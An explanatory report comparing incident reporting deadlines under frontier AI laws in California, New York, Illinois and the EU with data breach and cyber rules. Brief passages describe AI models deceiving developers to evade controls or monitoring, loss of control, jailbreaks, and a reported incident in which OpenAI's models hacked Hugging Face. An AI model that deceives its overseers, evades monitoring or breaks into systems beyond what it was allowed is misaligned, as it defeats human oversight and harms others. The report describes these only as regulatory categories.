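# Reporting deadlines for frontier AI incidents compared with data breach and cyber incident rules

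## How a reporting deadline works

An incident reporting deadline is a legal limit on how long an organisation may wait before telling an authority, or the people affected, that something has gone wrong. Data breach and cybersecurity laws have set such limits for many years. Since 2025, legislators have extended them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that train them. California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice specifies the deadlines.

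These rules set very different deadlines for much the same event. A developer has 15 days to report in California, 72 hours in New York or Illinois, and between 2 and 15 days under the EU Code, depending on the harm. The three state laws are otherwise very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, called them "substantially harmonized", while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) noted that California's reporting window is much longer. However, the number of days is a poor guide to which rule is stricter, because the laws start counting from different moments.

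### The parts of a reporting duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, lists what any reporting scheme has to specify: which events count, what information to send, who must or may send it, and who receives it. The list leaves out timing. A law with a deadline also sets when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts, and usually includes a penalty and some rule about follow-up reports.

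The duty to report normally falls on whoever controls the thing that failed. In the state AI laws, this is the frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill behind the Illinois law, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Members of the public may also report incidents in all three states, with no deadline.

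The threshold fixes how bad, or how certain, an event must be before anyone has to report it. Small differences in wording matter a lot. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the theft counts as a critical safety incident under the Illinois definition only if death or bodily injury results. The EU Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists theft of the weights itself as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, instead makes every personal data breach reportable unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

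Reporting rules set how certain a developer must be before it has to report, as well as how severe the incident must be. New York and Illinois require a report once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer cannot wait for proof. Signatories to the EU Code must report when they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to the harm.

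The clock start is the moment from which the deadline runs, and the length is the time allowed. Some laws require prompt notice and also set a maximum time. The GDPR requires notice "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours. Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* describes the 72 hours as an outer limit, so an organisation able to notify on the first day must do so. The state AI laws set a time limit without also requiring prompt notice. A California developer that is ready to report on day 2 may lawfully wait until day 15, unless someone is in imminent danger. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counts in business days and gives listed companies four to disclose a material cyber incident. Tech Jacks Solutions compared this period with the 72 hours in the Illinois bill while the bill was pending. If both periods start on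 a Friday evening, the 72 hours end on Monday evening and the four business days end on Thursday.

Legislators can also change a deadline's length while leaving the rest of the duty unchanged, or nearly so. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* describes a proposal to extend the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours. It was still a proposal in October 2026, when White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states had agreed on their position but the European Parliament had not.

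Who receives the report largely determines what can happen next. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), New York's to an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), and Illinois's to both the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can sue. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws, whereas a company that reports an incident to the SEC does so in a public filing.

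The first report can be very brief. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, as enacted, a developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" file an amended report. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the California text published by Counsel Stack contain the same option. The EU Code uses staged reporting. Its first report must cover much more, including the resulting harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but the analysis of root causes can come later. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The GDPR has a looser form of staged reporting that lets an organisation supply information in phases, according to Legiscope's *GDPR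 Article 33 on EUR-Lex*.

The last part of a reporting rule is the penalty, which doesn't always apply to everyone who must report. In Illinois, every frontier developer must report, but only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, face the civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### Detection lag and filing lag

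Suppose an intruder enters a company's network on day 0. On day 40 an engineer notices strange traffic. The company investigates, and by day 55 it understands what the intruder did and what harm followed. It files a report on day 58. The incident is serious enough to meet every law's reporting threshold.

The first 40 days are detection lag, the time between an event and the organisation learning of it. Filing lag is the time between the start of the clock and the report, and it is the only part that a deadline limits. In this example, the filing lag depends on when the clock starts. If the clock starts on day 40, the company took 18 days to report, which is late under both a 72-hour rule and a 15-day rule. If it starts on day 55, the company took three days, which is on time under both rules, though with no more than a few hours to spare under the 72-hour rule.

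A 15-day deadline can produce an earlier report than a 72-hour deadline if its clock starts sooner. For example, a company might first notice an incident on day 40 and fully understand it on day 55. If it always files at the last permitted moment, it would file on day 55 under a limit of 15 days from first noticing, and on day 58 under a limit of 72 hours from full understanding.

Real clocks start at various points between those two days. Helbing places the GDPR's start at sufficient certainty that personal data are affected, which here would probably be close to day 55. New York and Illinois start the clock when facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so some day in the 40s is more likely, depending on what the investigators found and when. California counts from "discovering" the incident, but the section that sets the deadline doesn't define the word. A bold lawyer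 would count from day 55, but a cautious one would count from day 40, so the 15 days would expire on the day the company first understands what happened.

The EU has two starting points for the deadline. Signatories to the Code count from when they become aware of their model's involvement, which could be well after they learn of the incident itself. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, the European Commission's *Article 73* reproduces a stricter rule. The maximum reporting period runs from awareness of the incident, and it can start when the business using the system becomes aware.

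None of these clocks starts on day 0. If the company had filed on day 43, three days after the engineer's discovery, the authorities would still have learned of the intrusion 43 days after it began. Legislators need other tools to shorten the delay before the clock starts. Under the Code, for example, signatories commit to checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to telling users and downstream companies how to report incidents to them. The drafters call for continuous record-keeping because the relevant information is scattered and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of an incident. Bommasani and colleagues argue that accurate reports depend on organisations being equipped to monitor for the event.

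### What the deadlines are for

How long a reporting deadline can reasonably be depends on what the recipient will do with the report. Reporting laws have at least four purposes, and each suits a different deadline.

Emergency responders need to hear about an incident within hours. Police, hospitals or a grid operator can act on a rough account of what is happening and where, before the cause is known. All three state AI laws therefore separately require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Code's shortest limit, two days, is for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A fast report is most useful while somebody can still prevent some of the harm. In the invented example, a quick report on day 40 is much more useful if the intruder is still inside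 the network than if the intruder left on day 1.

Warning victims takes longer because the organisation has to find out who they are. People whose data has leaked can change passwords or freeze their credit, and each week of delay gives criminals more time to use the data before victims act. But if the organisation sends notices before it knows whose records leaked, it will frighten some people needlessly and miss others. That is a reason to allow weeks for notifying victims, as US breach notice laws commonly do, while still requiring early notice to a regulator.

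Investors all need to learn at the same time how much an incident matters to the company's value. The SEC's clock therefore starts when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This protects investors from premature guesses, but it also gives the company that has to file some control over when the clock starts.

Learning across an industry is the slowest purpose of reporting, because other developers want to know an incident's cause, which takes time to establish. A complete report after two months is more useful to them than three sentences after three days. Bommasani and colleagues expect pooled reports to expose weaknesses that several systems share, and harms that no regulator thought to list in advance. They also recommend starting with a tightly defined set of reportable harms, because broad criteria elsewhere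 have sometimes produced so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find. The states plan to publish anonymised summaries only once a year, from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, so it makes no difference to the summaries whether a report arrived on day 3 or day 15. Faster reporting does matter when attackers are already using a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak often works on models from several developers, so the others need to hear about it within days.

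Regulators have their own reasons to want early notice. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk systems lists timely corrective measures, company responsibility for products, and public trust among the aims of reporting. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) mentions early detection of risks and accountability. Early notice can also protect evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

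The state AI laws already set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent danger to life. The ordinary deadline, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, applies to incidents where that danger has passed or never existed. So the case for New York's shorter deadline rests mainly on the other uses of early notice, such as alerting other developers, preserving evidence or letting the state step in before a problem recurs. These are reasonable grounds, but they depend on an office that reads the reports promptly and acts on them. Bommasani and colleagues count the staff and money needed for this among the main difficulties of any reporting scheme.

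### The deadlines side by side

The table lists the AI rules first, then the older breach and cyber rules. HIPAA is the US health privacy law. CIRCIA is the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, and its row gives the terms of the statute. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, receives CIRCIA reports.

| Regime | Clock start | Length | Recipient | Later reports |
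|---|---|---|---|---|
| California frontier AI law | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Optional |
| New York frontier AI law | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, from discovery of that risk | Office within DFS; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Optional |
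| Illinois frontier AI law | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, from discovery of that risk | State emergency management agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Optional |
| EU Code of Practice (most powerful models) | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | At least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
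| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Awareness of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | National market surveillance authority | Complete report after an incomplete first one |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection authority | Information in phases |
| US state breach notice laws | Usually discovery of the breach | Commonly 30 to 60 days; no fixed number in many states | Affected residents, often also the state attorney general | Varies |
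| HIPAA | Discovery of the breach | 60 days | Affected patients and the federal health department; the media for large breaches | Further notices to patients as information emerges |
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Required when substantial new information appears |
| Federal bank regulators' rule | Determination that an incident has occurred | 36 hours | The bank's main federal regulator | None required |
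| Federal pipeline security directive | Identification of the incident | 24 hours | CISA | Supplement to an incomplete first report |
| New York local governments | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | State homeland security and emergency services division | Explanation within 30 days of a ransom payment |
| DFS cybersecurity rule (financial firms) | Determination that an incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after an extortion payment | DFS | Continuing duty to update |
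| SEC cyber incident rule | Company's finding that the incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing | Amended filing for details missing at first |

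## The California, New York and Illinois deadlines

California wrote most of the text that New York and Illinois later adopted. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047, which would have required developers to put safety measures in place before training the largest models. He then commissioned the expert study that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. A second bill, SB 53, took up some of their recommendations and became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the full text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, called the new bill much narrower than the vetoed one.

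New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and in March 2026 the state replaced its text with one much closer to California's law. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to report an event only if it is a critical safety incident. All three states define the term in the same four parts:

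- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

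A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and falls in a company's share price.

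Three of the four parts require actual harm. Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. To meet opponents' concerns, the bill's sponsors accepted changes that included limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The parts require very different amounts of harm. A single injury is enough if it results from weight theft or loss of control. Property damage counts only under the catastrophic risk part, where the natural reading is that it must exceed $1 billion. If thieves copied a model's weights and used the model to steal $900 million from banks without hurting anyone, the developer would probably have nothing to report in any of the three states. A prosecutor could argue that smaller losses also count as harm from a catastrophic risk because the risk had started to come true, but that is a strained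 reading of the text.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second, wider definition that also covers weight theft if it damages property. That definition only helps determine which employees the provisions protect, so it doesn't add to what a developer must report.

The deception part is the only one that covers a near miss, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer. A model that tricks a customer or breaks into another company's computers falls outside it unless the model also deceives its developer. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The developer must also judge whether the behaviour shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and none of the laws gives a baseline for measuring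 the increase.

### Counting 15 days and 72 hours

California's reporting period starts at discovery of an incident, and Illinois's starts at reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York's 72 hours start at either reasonable belief or the developer's own determination that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

New York's "or" could cause a dispute that Illinois's version avoids. If a developer could choose the later of the determination date and the reasonable-belief date, it could postpone its determination for as long as it liked, and the reasonable-belief test would have no effect. So the earlier date should govern, and in practice that will nearly always be the date of reasonable belief. The determination test would then matter only for a developer that reached a conclusion on thin evidence.

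The reasonable-belief test also depends on what the developer knows, even if nobody there has concluded that an incident occurred. If a company's engineers have the relevant facts, the deadline may already be running while its lawyers are still debating. None of the laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, which could matter a lot in a firm with thousands of staff.

Because most of the definition requires harm, the clock often can't start until long after the developer knows that something is wrong. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March and the developer notices on 3 March. The developer has no duty to report yet because nobody has been hurt. On 20 April someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital's systems, and a patient dies as a result. The developer learns on 10 May that its model was involved. If it files at the deadline, New York and Illinois receive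 the report on 13 May and California on 25 May, about ten and twelve weeks after the developer discovered the theft. The definition accounts for 68 days of the delay in all three states, and California's longer deadline adds 12 days to its wait.

New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which probably includes every large commercial model. From January 2027 most frontier developers will therefore have to meet all three deadlines, and in practice they will work to the shortest. A developer that has told New York it reasonably believes an incident occurred would struggle to tell California that it hasn't yet discovered one. It could still lawfully report to California up to 12 days later, but the states ask for the same information, so it would have little reason to write two reports.

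### Whether the 24-hour notice replaces the report

In emergencies, all three laws require developers to notify an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the office that receives ordinary reports, and the laws don't specify what the developer must tell it.

Some evidence suggests that this notice replaces the ordinary report. In the text that Counsel Stack publishes, California's 15-day duty applies "subject to" the 24-hour paragraph. The committee's opening summary of SB 53 also describes the two limits as alternatives, with 15 days applying "unless the incident presents an imminent threat".

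The better reading is that a developer owes both reports. "Subject to" determines which rule prevails when two conflict, and these don't conflict, since a company can call the police on the first day and write to Cal OES on the tenth. Later in the same analysis, the committee states that a developer that has alerted law enforcement would "still have 15 days" to report to Cal OES. The alternative reading would also be odd, because Cal OES has to review incident reports and summarise them each year, yet it could miss the most dangerous incidents entirely.

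Lawyers read the other two statutes the same way. New York copied the "subject to" wording, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) advises that a developer that has gone to the police must still report to the state within 72 hours. Illinois left that phrase out, and Morrison Foerster describes the 24-hour notice as separate.

The ordinary 15-day deadline still runs from discovery of the incident, even if the developer also has to send an emergency notice. If a developer discovers an incident on day 0 and realises on day 10 that lives are at risk, it must alert an authority by day 11 and report to Cal OES by day 15.

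The emergency rule is also narrower than it looks, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The committee's example is a developer that detects that its model helped to develop a bioweapon. If nobody has been hurt yet, that discovery does not seem to fit any part of the definition unless the model also deceived its developer. The developer would presumably call the police anyway, but these three laws may not require it to.

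### The contents of a report and who can read it

Each state has to set up a reporting system that asks for four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the developer's own company

The fourth item matters because companies often use their strongest models internally before release, when outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem. Large frontier developers must separately send each state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets or agrees to another schedule.

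The list leaves out the date on which the developer discovered the incident. Every ordinary deadline in the three laws runs from when the developer discovered, determined or learned the relevant facts, so an official who has only the four required items can't tell whether the report was on time. If a developer files a report on 30 June about an incident on 1 March, it might have discovered the incident on 29 June or on 1 March. The agencies could add a question about the discovery date to their forms or ask each developer directly.

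Because amended reports are optional, the state could receive only the first few sentences, which are a weak basis for learning what caused an incident.

SB 53 keeps the reports out of public records on the ground that publishing them might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. CalMatters (2025) counted this among the law's shortcomings, because its transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility".

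In California, Cal OES or the Attorney General may send the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has the same rule. New York's rule is looser, because its office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion and may, but need not, consider the same risks. The office must also consider sending reports to the state Attorney General, who enforces the act.

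None of the laws directs the agencies to warn other developers. An agency might do so informally, but a company that suffers an attack can't count on the state to alert its competitors within days. This makes it much less persuasive to argue for a short deadline on the grounds that other companies need to hear about a shared weakness quickly.

### Penalties

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue. New York and Illinois have the same maximum penalties as each other, rising to $3 million for repeat violations. None of the three laws sets a civil penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report.

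These are small sums for the companies concerned. California can fine only companies with annual revenue above $500 million under this provision, so the maximum for one violation is at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The maximum is the same whether a report is one day late or never filed, although a court could treat the second as more severe. New York and Illinois do use a daily penalty elsewhere in their acts. They charge large developers $1,000 for each day they operate without filing a disclosure statement, a short form that identifies the company, its owners and its contact people.

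Developers may fear embarrassment more than the fine, because a lawsuit would make public an incident that a report would have kept confidential. The best-known allegation under SB 53 so far concerns a different duty. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control.

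### Rulemaking and the federal alternative

New York gave its regulator much more power to fill gaps than California did. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 2026 bill that rewrote the law, lets the new office within DFS adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. The office may also consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It could therefore define a "determination", ask for the date of discovery or require follow-up reports. It presumably couldn't change the 72-hour deadline, which is in the statute.

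Cal OES has no comparable power. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but the Legislature removed that provision. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The definition of critical safety incident isn't on its list, so the Legislature will get no formal prompt to revise it if it proves too narrow. Illinois's act has no general rulemaking clause either, but the state's emergency management agency must include any recommended changes to the act in its annual report. New York's office must do the same.

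New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to pay a share of the cost of administering each state's act, and officials will learn from the disclosure statements which companies they supervise and whom to call. SB 53 has neither arrangement, so Cal OES depends on the state budget for the staff that Bommasani and colleagues thought any reporting scheme would need.

All three states allow for a federal rule to apply in place of their own. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and doing so satisfies California's reporting rules. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it also violates California law.

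The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so Cal OES might not learn of incidents at developers that choose this route. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send the DFS office a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. Illinois is stricter, accepting a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits comparable to the state's own. A federal rule with a 15-day limit could satisfy California, but New York and Illinois probably couldn't call it substantially equivalent to their 72-hour limits.

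### How New York kept its 72 hours

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. By September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had told legislators that the two bills defined risks and incidents similarly but set significantly different deadlines.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Wiley, the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

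The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. Large parts of the new article match SB 53 word for word, including the definition of critical safety incident. The amendment kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but cut the penalties by 90% and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
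| Clock start | Discovery of the incident | Becoming aware of the incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Highest penalty, first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty, later violations | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

The 72-hour limit may have stayed partly because Hochul's objection about vagueness doesn't apply to a number of hours. Another reason may be that DFS, which will receive the reports, already gives financial firms 72 hours to report cyber incidents. Both explanations are guesses.

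Illinois then chose New York's 72-hour limit over California's 15 days.

These statutes may not last in their present form, because the federal government opposes separate state rules for AI. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine names the New York and California laws as prime targets for a challenge under the order.

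### Industry's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet made the fullest objection to the reporting duty in a joint letter on SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. They called the 15-day limit inflexible because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovery. They thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also complained that terms in the whistleblower provisions, such as "specific and substantial danger", were inherently subjective.

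The complaint about missing facts is weak under the current law, because an honest but incomplete first report would meet the requirement. The report needs a date, a reason and a short description, and the developer can amend it later. A 60-day grace period would also have made the deadline mostly ineffective, because a company that missed the deadline could have waited for the state to object and then filed without penalty.

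The complaint about vagueness is stronger, even though the groups aimed it at a different part of the bill. A developer that catches a model hiding its actions has to decide whether the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reasonable engineers will disagree, and in New York and Illinois they will have three days to decide once the facts support a reasonable belief. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to set up internal procedures that can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet the 72-hour limit. These procedures are a burden even for a company that never files a report. A cautious company might file whenever it is in doubt, while another might decide that nothing ever qualifies.

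Not every developer opposed the duty. Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that the law would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Illinois's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but a prominent dispute there was over the requirement for annual independent audits, which Capitol News Illinois describes as a point of contention for TechNet and others in the industry.

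### What California has received so far

Cal OES runs an online portal where frontier developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents in confidence. Large developers also use it to submit summaries of their internal risk assessments. In August 2026, the portal's public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gave no count of the reports received, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature*, a list of the agency's official reports, included none on AI incidents.

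The first figures should come in the annual summary, which Cal OES must produce "beginning January 1, 2027" and send to the Legislature and the Governor. The statute sets no deadline for the summary, so it could appear at any point in the year. It will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The agency must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

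Cal OES must also anonymise and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymising the reports will be difficult because the law covers so few companies. If the agency received two reports in the first year, almost any detail could identify the developer, so it might publish little more than the number of reports.

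A low number of reports, or zero, would be hard to interpret. It could mean that few events met the law's narrow definition, or that developers failed to report those that did. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a separate annual summary of whistleblower reports, which will provide a partial check. Whistleblowers at the frontier developers can legally disclose that their employer has broken SB 53, including by failing to report an incident.

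## The European Union's staggered AI deadlines

The EU's deadlines vary with the kind of harm and come from two separate reporting duties in the AI Act. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models, which other companies can build into almost any product. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished products rather than models. One failure can trigger both duties. If a company builds a high-risk system on another company's systemic-risk model and the system injures somebody, the company that built the system has to report under Article 73, and the model's developer may have to report under Article 55.

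The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

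### Deadlines by type of harm

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but it doesn't set a number of days. The Code sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it, while Article 73 sets its own deadlines in law.

| Type of harm | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
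|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms people across several member states) | No separate limit | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

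The Code sets a shorter reporting deadline for a cyberattack than for a death, probably because a fast report can still help to contain a breach but can't reverse a death. That reasoning is incomplete, since a model that has contributed to one death could contribute to another.

The Code differs most from the state laws in its five-day limit. In the earlier example of stolen weights, New York and Illinois received a report on 13 May, about ten weeks after the developer noticed the theft. A signatory to the Code would have to tell the AI Office by 8 March.

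However, the Act itself may not cover such a theft. Its definition of a serious incident, as set out by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes the harms in the table except widespread infringements and cybersecurity breaches. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so a developer could argue that a theft of weights isn't a serious incident until it harms somebody. The Code's drafters clearly intended otherwise, because they named the theft of weights as an example. The argument would be stronger for a company that hasn't signed the Code.

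### When the clocks start

The Code's reporting period can start before the developer has to report anything. It starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, but the developer only has to report once it at least reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm, which may be much later.

Suppose a developer learns on day 0 that intruders who broke into a bank's network had an account with the developer's chatbot and used it that week. On day 8 the developer finds logs suggesting that the model found the flaw they exploited. If the clock started on day 0, the five-day deadline passed before the developer had any duty to report. Starting the clock on day 8, when the developer first had grounds to suspect its model, would be more sensible. The Code also relaxes the deadlines "in exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define. A cautious company would still count from day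 0.

Suspicion is a lower standard than the "reasonable belief" that New York and Illinois use. A developer with a few logs that suggest an incident might have to report to the AI Office while it could still justify not reporting to the states.

Under Article 73, a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. If somebody has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The outer limits of 2, 10 and 15 days run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider that takes three weeks to find the cause can therefore miss the deadline even if it reports on the day it finds it.

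It is less clear whose awareness counts. The reporting periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware. On a strict reading, a hospital's knowledge of an incident could start the reporting period for the software company that provides the system, even if the company hasn't heard about the incident. On a milder reading, the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer itself has to report. The paragraph allowing an incomplete first report supports the milder reading, because it uses the same phrase to refer to whoever files the report.

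### An injured person who later dies

The deadline for reporting an incident can change after the reporting period has begun. Suppose that in 2028 an ambulance service uses a high-risk AI system to rank emergency calls. A software company built the system on a general-purpose model whose developer has signed the Code. On day 0 the system ranks a call too low, the ambulance arrives late, and the patient suffers serious harm. The ambulance service and the software company learn of the incident on day 1. The model's developer learns on day 6 that its model was involved. At this point, the software company and the model's developer each have 15 days to report. The patient then dies on day 9, and both companies learn of the death that day.

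| | Software company (Article 73) | Model developer (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock start | Day 1 | Day 6 |
| Deadline for a serious injury | Day 16 | Day 21 |
| Deadline for a death | Day 11 | Day 16 |
| Time left on day 9, after the death | 2 days instead of 7 | 7 days instead of 12 |

The table assumes that the deadline is still counted from the original start date when the harm gets worse. Neither the Code nor Article 73 has a rule for this, and the assumption fails if the patient dies later. If the patient died on day 13, the software company's 10 days to report a death would already have ended on day 11. It would be fairer to treat the death as a new fact with its own 10 days, ending on day 23. The company would still have to report the injury by day 16, and it could hardly leave the death out of that report.

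The software company should report earlier than any of these dates, because Article 73 requires a report as soon as a causal link is reasonably likely. The Code's timetable has no similar instruction for the model's developer, although "without undue delay" in Article 55 has much the same effect. Either company could avoid the problem by treating every life-threatening injury as a 10-day case from the start.

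### Initial, interim and final reports

The table lists what each of the Code's staged reports must contain.

| Report | Due | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after awareness of the model's involvement | Start and end dates; harm and victims; chain of events; model involved; evidence of its involvement; the company's response; what the company recommends that authorities do |
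| Interim | At least every four weeks after the initial report, until the incident is resolved | Corrections and any further information |
| Final | Within 60 days of resolution | All of the above, a root cause analysis, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses |

A company has to supply this information only to the best of its knowledge, and it must note in the report anything it doesn't yet know. A signatory also has to keep its records of an incident for at least five years.

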